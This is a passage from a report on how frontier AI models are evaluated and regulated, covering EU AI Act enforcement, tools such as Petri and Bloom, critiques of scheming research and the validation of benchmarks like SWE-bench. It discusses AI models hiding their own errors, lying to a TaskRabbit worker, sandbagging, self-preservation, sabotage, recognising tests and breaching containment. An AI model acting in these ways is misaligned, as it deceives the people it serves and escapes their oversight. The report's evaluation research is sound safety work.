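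Balancing decides between the two remaining evaluations. The simulation is 30 points more effective but takes another 21 person-weeks. The extra work could easily be justified for a large developer whose model is close to a dangerous threshold, and excessive for a small company with a much weaker model. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the model's estimated risk, the confidence in that estimate and the developer's size. They would also consider how far the developer's constraints are self-inflicted, which presumably means that a company can't choose an early launch date and then argue that it has no time for testing. Because EU law also includes a precautionary principle, they give considerable weight to testing until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimate.

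The effectiveness column is the weak point, because no such single score exists. One test may be more realistic and another more rigorous, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs several measures and, in the end, a normative judgment. If the red-teamers in the example found kinds of misbehaviour that the agent tasks could not reveal, red-teaming would no longer be clearly inferior and might return to the frontier. The more dimensions a regulator counts, the fewer evaluations it can rule out as unnecessary, and the more it has to settle by balancing, the step where the law gives it the most discretion. In the article's case study of three cyber tests (compared in a later section), all three were necessary at some level of effectiveness.

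The framework is still useful, because it forces a regulator to say which alternative it considered and a company to say which cheaper test would have done as well. But it can't yet produce answers. Mougan and colleagues leave three research questions open:

1. How much information must an evaluation provide to count as suitable?
2. How can anyone tell when two evaluations are equally effective, so that the less burdensome one should be preferred?
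3. How can evaluators reduce the cost and intrusiveness of a test without losing information, and how should they handle the trade-offs that remain?

Nine of the 22 authors list the AI Office as an affiliation, and two more work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They write in a personal capacity, and the article states that their views do not necessarily reflect the Commission's. A company can reasonably take the article as a sign of how the regulator's staff think, but can't rely on it as guidance.

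### American guidance and state law

Federal guidance in the United States is voluntary and focuses on how to do individual tests well. In early 2026, NIST issued a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and a paper on statistical models for analysing benchmark results. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The statistical paper distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent.

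Whether a claim covers only the questions tested or all questions of that kind can change a decision. Say a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80%. If the claim covers only those 200 questions, the main uncertainty is whether the model would answer them the same way again. If it covers all questions of that kind, the 200 are a sample, and the standard error is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval then runs from roughly 74% to 86%, so a company whose policy sets a threshold at 78% couldn't be confident whether the model was above or below it.

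This guidance is more specific than the European Code about what "large enough sample sizes" might mean, but its scope is much narrower. Good statistics on a benchmark do not show that the benchmark measures a dangerous ability, and they help little with expert red-teaming. The guidance also does not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable for a release.

State laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, how they use outside assessors, and how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The EU Code instead calls for developers to go beyond what the industry already agrees on. As signed, SB 53 did not require an independent audit or set its own standard of validity for tests.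 New York's RAISE Act, described in the previous section, also relies on published safety frameworks.

If a company's framework promises a red-team exercise before every major release, an auditor can fairly easily check whether the exercise took place. It is much harder to judge whether two days of red-teaming by three people was enough, unless the framework or some outside standard specifies what counts as enough. A developer that promised little could pass such an audit more easily than one that promised a lot.

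In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that Europe should make its evaluation and documentation requirements clear and cheap enough for developers to reuse elsewhere. A regulator in one country could then interpret results from a third-party evaluator in another. An American auditor with no detailed standard to apply could use a European Model Report as a starting point, if the developer shares it.

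### What the AI Office has requested so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. On its AI Act Service Desk, it described technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and said it can use formal powers if discussion is not sufficient.

The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the earlier date fits better because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU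 on safety, transparency measures*.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Borak's report, citing a Commission spokesman, uses the figure of more than 30 for the requests as a whole, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about their testing. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its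 tests.

The Commission was reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which also notes that a request does not establish a breach. The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped human control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked them to report every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and safety practices as a result. Independent experts on the Act's scientific panel contributed questions. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions first enforcement actions but no judgment on whether any company's evaluations were rigorous enough.

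The AI Office has made more visible progress on who may do the testing. The Code lists indicative qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, three years' work in the field, or having designed a recognised test. In July 2026 the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score external evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records positive feedback along with questions and concerns, and describes the Office's views as subject to change. Such scores could help a company choose evaluators, but even a well-qualified and independent team can produce poor results if it has only a week to do the work.

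Article 92 of the Act also allows the Office to evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Office would then have to choose a test that is suitable, necessary and balanced while the three research questions are still open.

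## Building an evaluation in days or weeks: what it delivers and how it fails

When a risk is new, a regulator or company may have no established test for it, so somebody has to build one. A rough version can take less than a week.

Say a shop uses an AI agent to order its stock, and the manager suspects that the agent hides its own mistakes. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the suspected behaviour and what would count as seeing it. Here, the agent deletes or changes an entry in the order log to conceal an error, without anyone asking it to.
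2. Write a scenario. The agent has ordered 500 tins of soup instead of 50, it can edit the log, and the manager wants a weekly report.
3. Build a few tasks from it, by hand or with a model's help, such as five shops with five different mistakes. Make a second copy of each with no mistake in it.
4. Run several models on every task, several times each, because a model can behave differently from one run to the next.
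5. Read the transcripts, which are the full records of what each model wrote and did.
6. State the result as an existence proof: this model did this, in this setup, in this many runs.

The copies without a mistake are the control condition. Suppose one model edits the log in 6 of its 25 runs with a mistake. If it also does so in 5 of the 25 runs without one, it is probably just tidying the log. If it never does so without a mistake, concealment becomes a more plausible explanation. If all 50 runs were equally likely to produce an edit, all six edits would fall in the group with a mistake only about 1% of the time. (The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the runs reuse the same five shops.)

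Four models would produce 200 transcripts. Reading that many takes days, so evaluators increasingly give the first reading to another model.

### Tools that automate the work

Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a "seed instruction" that describes a situation in ordinary language. An "auditor" model then simulates everyone and everything the model under test interacts with. In the shop example, it would write the manager's messages and make up the contents of the order log. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user, and researchers read the transcripts with the most interesting scores.

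Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The company says its researchers once took more than an afternoon to build a test of how far models rely on their written reasoning, and about 15 minutes to rebuild it in Petri a few months later. The comparison slightly overstates the time Petri saves, because by then the researchers knew what test they wanted.

When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Consistent scores can still be wrong. GPT-5, for example, rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anthropic advises researchers to check a sample of transcripts themselves and says Petri does not replace careful human review.

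Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool. Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Bloom works in four stages:

- **Understanding:** a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
- **Ideation:** it writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
- **Rollout:** it acts out each scenario with the model under test.
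- **Judgment:** a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The team took a few days to design and generate tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, then ran them on 16 models. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of Bloom's judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped Claude's result.

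They also gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary versions. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is encouraging, though a model instructed to misbehave is probably easier to detect than one with a subtle fault from training.

The choice of auditor, the model that runs the scenarios, can change the result a lot. One altered model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. With most auditors, it scored about six points higher than the ordinary version, but with GPT-5 the gap was only one point. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the behaviour.

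Bloom is also a poor choice for checking whether code works or a calculation is right, because its judge may not be able to verify either. Bloom simulates tools and users, so it can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences.

Newer versions have mostly tried to make the tests more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. The filter and edits to the older seeds together produced a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But the edits often made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models then seemed to miss them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in the new version could therefore mean either that the model behaved well or that it didn't notice the opportunity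 to misbehave.

Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, with the release of version 3.0 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026). Petri now includes Bloom, and an add-on called Dish can test a model with the instructions and software it has in real use. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

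People still have to supply the ideas. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were good at producing variations on a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. That may not have changed much. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review).

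### The case for speed and breadth

The simplest argument for quick tests is that people will make decisions about a model using whatever evidence exists at the time. Some critics of quick tests accept part of this argument. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) grant that including every possible control condition could delay a study until it has much less impact. They accept that researchers should sometimes release rougher reports early, but think the field has gone too far towards speed.

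The objection is that a rough result can be worse than none. With no test, the shop's manager might let the agent draft orders but not send them. If a quick test found no problems, she might let it send them too. The argument for speed therefore works only if decision-makers give a rough result the little weight it deserves.

One argument for testing broadly is that a risk nobody examines produces no warning. Anthropic makes this argument for Petri, saying that a team that can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters.

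However, a broad set of shallow tests can produce a long list of clean results, and readers may take the length of the list as evidence of safety. The list of possible risks is also endless, so breadth needs some principle of selection. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worries that many proposals amount to doing something because something must be done. He asks whether evaluators can measure the risk rigorously, whether the test shows progress well before and after a single threshold, whether the ability is clearly worrying, and whether a result would lead to a useful response. An evaluator could apply these questions to a list of twenty suspected risks in an afternoon. (A later section compares broad and deep testing in numbers.)

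### Tests that age before anyone has validated them

A third reason for speed is that tests can go out of date before anyone has finished checking them. According to Anthropic, this happens when test material gets into the training data of new models, or when models improve until the test no longer measures anything interesting.

METR's best-known measurement shows the second problem. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR published its first horizons in March 2025 and enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026. It then re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because it could no longer get access to some of the others (METR, 2026). By May, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the enlarged set, and the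 strongest models had reached that range.

Estimates were imprecise even below the limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The previous, enlarged task set had therefore kept up with the strongest models for little more than three months, and its replacement took another six.

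Some outside checks came even later. In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

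Nine days after METR's update, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

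These checks largely arrived too late to help anyone who relied on the numbers in spring, but the method has outlasted the tasks. METR can use both analyses when it calculates horizons from its next set, and anyone who relied on the growth rate now has better reason to trust it. Slow validation is a poor use of time for a set of tasks that will last three months, but it makes more sense for a method that will last for years.

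New tasks don't fix every weakness, either. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. If he is right, replacing tasks faster would keep the scores up to date without making them more relevant to real work.

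Gupta and colleagues propose dealing with ageing evaluations differently, by keeping Bloom's description of a behaviour and generating harder scenarios as models improve. This is quick, but somebody still has to check that the new scenarios measure the same thing as the old ones.

### What early attempts teach

A first attempt can also show evaluators what they should have measured. Anthropic's researchers used Petri to study whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. At first the auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, so the researchers were testing whether the model followed hints. They then gave the auditor clearer instructions about when the model should act independently. From the transcripts, they also identified four factors that might affect whistleblowing, including whether the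 company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing, and varied these one at a time.

But researchers do not automatically learn from early attempts. Summerfield and colleagues describe how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers wrote down such impressive moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, then recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and funding for the research collapsed after he published.

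The field learned little about its main question from years of early attempts until Terrace kept complete records and counted. An evaluator in a hurry can at least save every transcript, including the dull ones.

### How rough results mislead

Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They argue that the evidence is often anecdotal, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming and often exaggerate their findings.

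Their best-known example of an anecdote concerns GPT-4. According to OpenAI's report on the model, it tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The episode shows that the model could produce such a lie, but not that it planned to recruit and deceive a stranger.

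A study that lacks a control can fail to rule out a more mundane explanation. In one study of "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. The researchers concluded that evaluators, including governments, must take sandbagging seriously. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the results are equally consistent with models following instructions.

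The prompt can also cause the behaviour less directly. Some studies tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then reveal that its developers want something else. If the model resists, it may have a hidden goal, or it may just be following one of two conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another dessert is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the alarming part of the original result came from its story.

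Their complaint about exaggeration is partly about wording. In one study, models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from an evaluation. The study's title says that models "often know when they are being evaluated", but recognising a test in someone else's transcript is different from recognising that one is being tested.

The critique relies on selected examples and does not count how many studies have each fault. It says that not every fault applies to every paper, and it praises some papers, including an Anthropic study in which the model expected retraining in one condition but not in the other. It does not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

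Summerfield and colleagues argue that the stakes should not change how anyone assesses evidence of scheming, although some researchers would say that any sign of it should count because scheming could be catastrophic. The stakes can still change what people do about the evidence. A company could reasonably add safeguards because of a 5% chance of serious harm without claiming that the chance is 50%.

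Adding a control condition is now often quick. In Anthropic's whistleblowing study, the researchers rewrote some scenarios so that the company was doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Models still sometimes tried to report it, though less often, which suggested that they were responding partly to the way the story was set up and not only to wrongdoing. With Petri, adding a control like this can take a few changed sentences, so lack of time is a weaker reason for leaving it out than it used to be.

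### Demonstrations, alarm and where the effort goes

An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by offering only an existence proof, which is much easier to support than an upper bound and may be enough to make a government or company act. Ngo expects demonstrations, along with model releases and "warning shots", to drive action much better than evaluations do by default.

Relying on demonstrations has two difficulties. First, even when evaluators carefully describe a test as a search for existence proofs, people will treat finding nothing as good news, especially when a release depends on not failing any test. Evaluators therefore can't ignore what a negative result means. Second, better methods would improve the demonstrations themselves, as the TaskRabbit story shows.

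Alarm over an evaluation that overstates how often models scheme can also draw people and money away from threats that deserve them more. *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne's response to *Lessons from a Chimp*, describes safety research as a problem of allocating these scarce resources. Evaluations first establish which threats exist, and an existence proof is enough for that. They then help show how severe each threat is, which requires knowing how often the behaviour would occur in real use and how much harm it would do. Funders and researchers can then put their effort where it helps most.

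Defenders of "scary demos" usually argue that they benefit everyone by attracting new money and talent. Mayne thinks the net effect on resources is probably positive, but lists three further problems. Repeated exaggeration could damage the field's credibility with funders and the public. New resources tend to go to the threat in the demonstration and are slow to move elsewhere. And researchers can't tell whether a remedy works if they measured the problem badly.

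Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of them working on scheming. A frightening demonstration brings in 15 newcomers to work on scheming and persuades 10 existing researchers to switch to it from other topics. The field grows to 115 researchers, but the number working on other topics falls from 80 to 70. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious scheming is, which the demonstration didn't measure. Mayne's argument is a reason for care, but he offers no data on how large these shifts are in practice.

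Mayne's account suggests that quick tests are useful for identifying threats. A week's work can show that a threat deserves consideration, provided that the evaluators rule out the obvious mundane explanations for the result. It usually can't show how much priority the threat should get relative to others.

### What a rough result must state

A decision-maker can use a rough result if its limits are easy to see. Most of the items below follow from the faults described above, and Gupta and colleagues similarly ask researchers to publish Bloom's settings alongside its scores. The examples continue the invented shop test, in which one evaluator ran four models. Filling in the list should take an hour or two, and it gives anyone following up a positive result a place to start.

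| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened, in which model and setup | Model A, which could edit the order log, deleted the record of its own ordering error |
| How many runs there were, and how many showed the behaviour | 6 of 25 runs for Model A; none of 75 for the other three models |
| The full prompts, with any hints or pressure | Nobody mentioned deleting entries, but the instructions praised "a clean record" |
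| The control condition and its result | No deletions in Model A's 25 runs without a mistake |
| Who or what scored the transcripts | A judge model scored all 200; the evaluator read every flagged transcript and 30 others |
| Any sign that the model recognised a test | Model A mentioned a possible test in 2 of the 6 runs |
| How hard the evaluator tried to bring the behaviour out | Four days' work, five scenarios, no further training of the models |
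| What the result does not support | Any estimate of how often this happens in real shops, or any claim that the other three models are safe |

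## Validating an evaluation: the steps, their cost and what they catch

Validation means checking a test's validity. It matters most when a company uses the test to clear a model, because a wrong clearance can be worse than none, as with the shop's ordering agent.

Suppose a company has built 50 hacking tasks on a simulated office network and will use the results to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. It should make eight checks, roughly in order, because ten repeat runs of a badly chosen task are wasted.

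### The claim and the risk scenario

The company first writes down the claim that the score should support and the score at which it would drop that claim. For example, it might write, "An untrained person could not take over an ordinary office network with this model's help, and we will drop this claim if the model completes more than five of the 50 tasks." This stops the company from choosing a convenient conclusion after seeing the score.

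Writing the claim down takes little effort, but companies don't always do it clearly. In Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear how high the estimate would have had to be to reach it.

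The claim also depends on assumptions, for example that the evaluators have thought of the main ways an attacker would use the model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify such assumptions in any safety plan. Otherwise a regulator has to guess which ones the developer has checked.

A badly chosen measure can undermine even a clear claim. Anthropic's set of recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), points out that when a company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. One common measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's objection that a model could refuse every question about suicide and score well, yet fail to direct anyone in crisis to human help. Anthropic recommends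 also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests.

The company then compares its tasks with the attack it is worried about. A real intruder has to get into the network, find the valuable machines, avoid notice and take the data out. If 45 of the 50 tasks are about getting in, the score mostly measures that one step. This comparison also catches tasks that somebody chose because they were easy to mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined what companies had published about their models and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI defends these question sets as the only evaluations that readers can easily compare across companies, but answering a question about a laboratory procedure is different from carrying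 it out.

Some risks have no public tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The test setting must also match the scenario. Anthropic advises evaluators not to test a model through its programming interface if the claim is about a consumer chatbot. Conversation length matters because people often extract harmful help gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who slowly presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative seeking a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless alone, so Anthropic simulates whole conversations and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate.

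### Auditing the tasks

Next, experts check whether a capable person could solve each task from the information given, and whether the scoring accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one.

Validation should start with a few automatic checks, such as running an agent that does nothing. Caban summarises a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of one benchmark's airline-booking tasks. This check costs almost nothing, and the benchmark's builders could have run it before anyone published a score.

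Expert audits take far more work. When OpenAI repaired SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. At an assumed half hour each, these roughly 5,100 reviews would take one person more than a year of full-time work. OpenAI kept 500 problems and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

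The audit still missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws.

OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass those 82, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

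The most common fault was a scoring test that required details missing from the task description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a model could fix the problem correctly but fail for choosing another name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem, for example, came from a software change that addressed three separate issues, but its description covered only one.

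Checks that take less work could probably have caught both examples in 2024. A script could list every name that a scoring test requires but that appears in neither the description nor the existing code. It could also list every problem whose original fix dealt with more than one issue. Engineers would have to sort through false alarms, and the script would miss subtler faults, but it would show them where to look hardest.

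OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI had another model question each frontier model for up to 15 turns, but Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem from its identification number alone. Asking a new model to reproduce a few problems from their numbers costs almost nothing, so a company could repeat this check with every release.

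OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had checked Pro for contamination but reported no comparable audit of the scoring tests, although Pro's tasks also came from the histories of software projects. The Center for AI Safety also relied on Pro, announcing in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track scores on the benchmark to "ground AI safety discussions".

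In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of them. Software agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher. Some faults lowered scores, while others raised them because the scoring tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

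Checking a small sample would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 30% of tasks are broken, the chance that ten tasks picked at random include no broken one is under 3%. A single engineer may miss faults that five would find, but reading ten tasks takes a few days at most. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported it to the maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had also removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

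Questions with one definite answer, like the very hard mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, need auditing too, because the official answer can be wrong. One check that takes little effort is to find questions where several models independently give the same answer but it differs from the official one, and ask an expert to review them. This works only once models are good enough to answer the questions, so it may not work on a new test. Florian Brand, a research engineer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, says that test builders moved from relying on undergraduates to doctoral students and then to leading experts, and that models now catch some of the experts' mistakes.

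Anthropic's November post suggests three priorities for developers: define what they want to measure, check AI graders against human judgment, and report uncertainty. These suit tests of how a model behaves in conversation, the post's main subject. But a team could follow all three with SWE-bench Pro and never notice the broken tasks, because scripts scored them rather than AI graders. For a test with scripted scoring, auditing a sample of tasks should rank at least as high as these three priorities.

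### People, elicitation and graders

Once the tasks are sound, the company measures how well people do on them. If security professionals complete 90% of the tasks and the model completes 25%, the model is well behind. If the professionals complete only 30%, the same 25% is alarming because the model nearly matches them. Human attempts also reveal tasks that nobody can complete.

A human comparison group is expensive because people have to do the tasks. Three professionals attempting 50 tasks at four hours each would need 600 hours, or 15 person-weeks. Asking people what they could have done alone is quicker. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. That is useful evidence, but people may misjudge what they could have done, and only a comparison group can show whether they did.

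The company also has to test its elicitation, in case a score is low because the evaluators used the model badly. The simplest check is to allow more attempts. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Attackers can often try repeatedly, so the higher figure may describe the risk better. Ten attempts use roughly ten times as much computing as one. A stronger check is to give a second team a week to raise the score with better tools and prompts. If the team succeeds easily, the first score was well below the model's limit.

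If an AI model grades the results, experts should grade a sample as well. Kumari reports that AI graders can miss harmful content and can favour long answers or models from their own developer. A grader might mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. If two experts each grade 100 transcripts at 20 minutes per transcript, they would need about 67 hours in total.

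Raw agreement between graders can be misleading. If two graders each pass 90% of transcripts at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If they actually agree on 90% of transcripts, this gives

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a closely related measure, for scores that decide whether a company can deploy a model. By that standard, 90% agreement in this example is far too low. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement at all. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the proportion in the whole field may differ.

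Caban also argues that errors at different stages multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through bad tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through poor grading, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban calls this a heuristic, and nobody can yet measure all three losses. It still suggests that a company gains little by perfecting its graders while a third of its tasks are broken.

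### How many tasks and attempts are enough

Say the model completes 25 of the 50 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task that matters, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 tasks, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

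A result of no successes needs a different calculation. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing 30 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^30. That chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so a model that fails all 30 could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes Anthropic's former practice of counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries, on the grounds that a model passing 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. To lower the upper limit on the true success rate to 1%, evaluators need about 300 attempts, all failures.

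| Independent tasks or attempts | Margin of error at a 50% pass rate | Highest success rate still plausible after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 9.5% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3.0% |
| 385 | ±5 points | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |

Comparing two models takes even more data. If each attempts a different random set of 50 tasks and scores around 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, so a new model that scores 12 points higher than its predecessor may be no better. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows the margin, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

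A company learns less from running the same 50 tasks eight times than from running 400 different tasks once. If the model always completes the same 25 tasks and always fails the rest, the extra runs add nothing to what the company knows about other tasks. If the model has an even chance of completing each task, the extra runs help almost as much as new tasks would. Most tests fall between these cases, so a company should run each task a few times to see how much the results vary, then decide whether to pay for more runs or more tasks.

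When a team repeats its own runs, it can repeat its mistakes too. Another team can catch them, but only if it knows the settings. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Publishing the settings takes little work for the company that ran the test, since it already has them.

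### Predicting something outside the test

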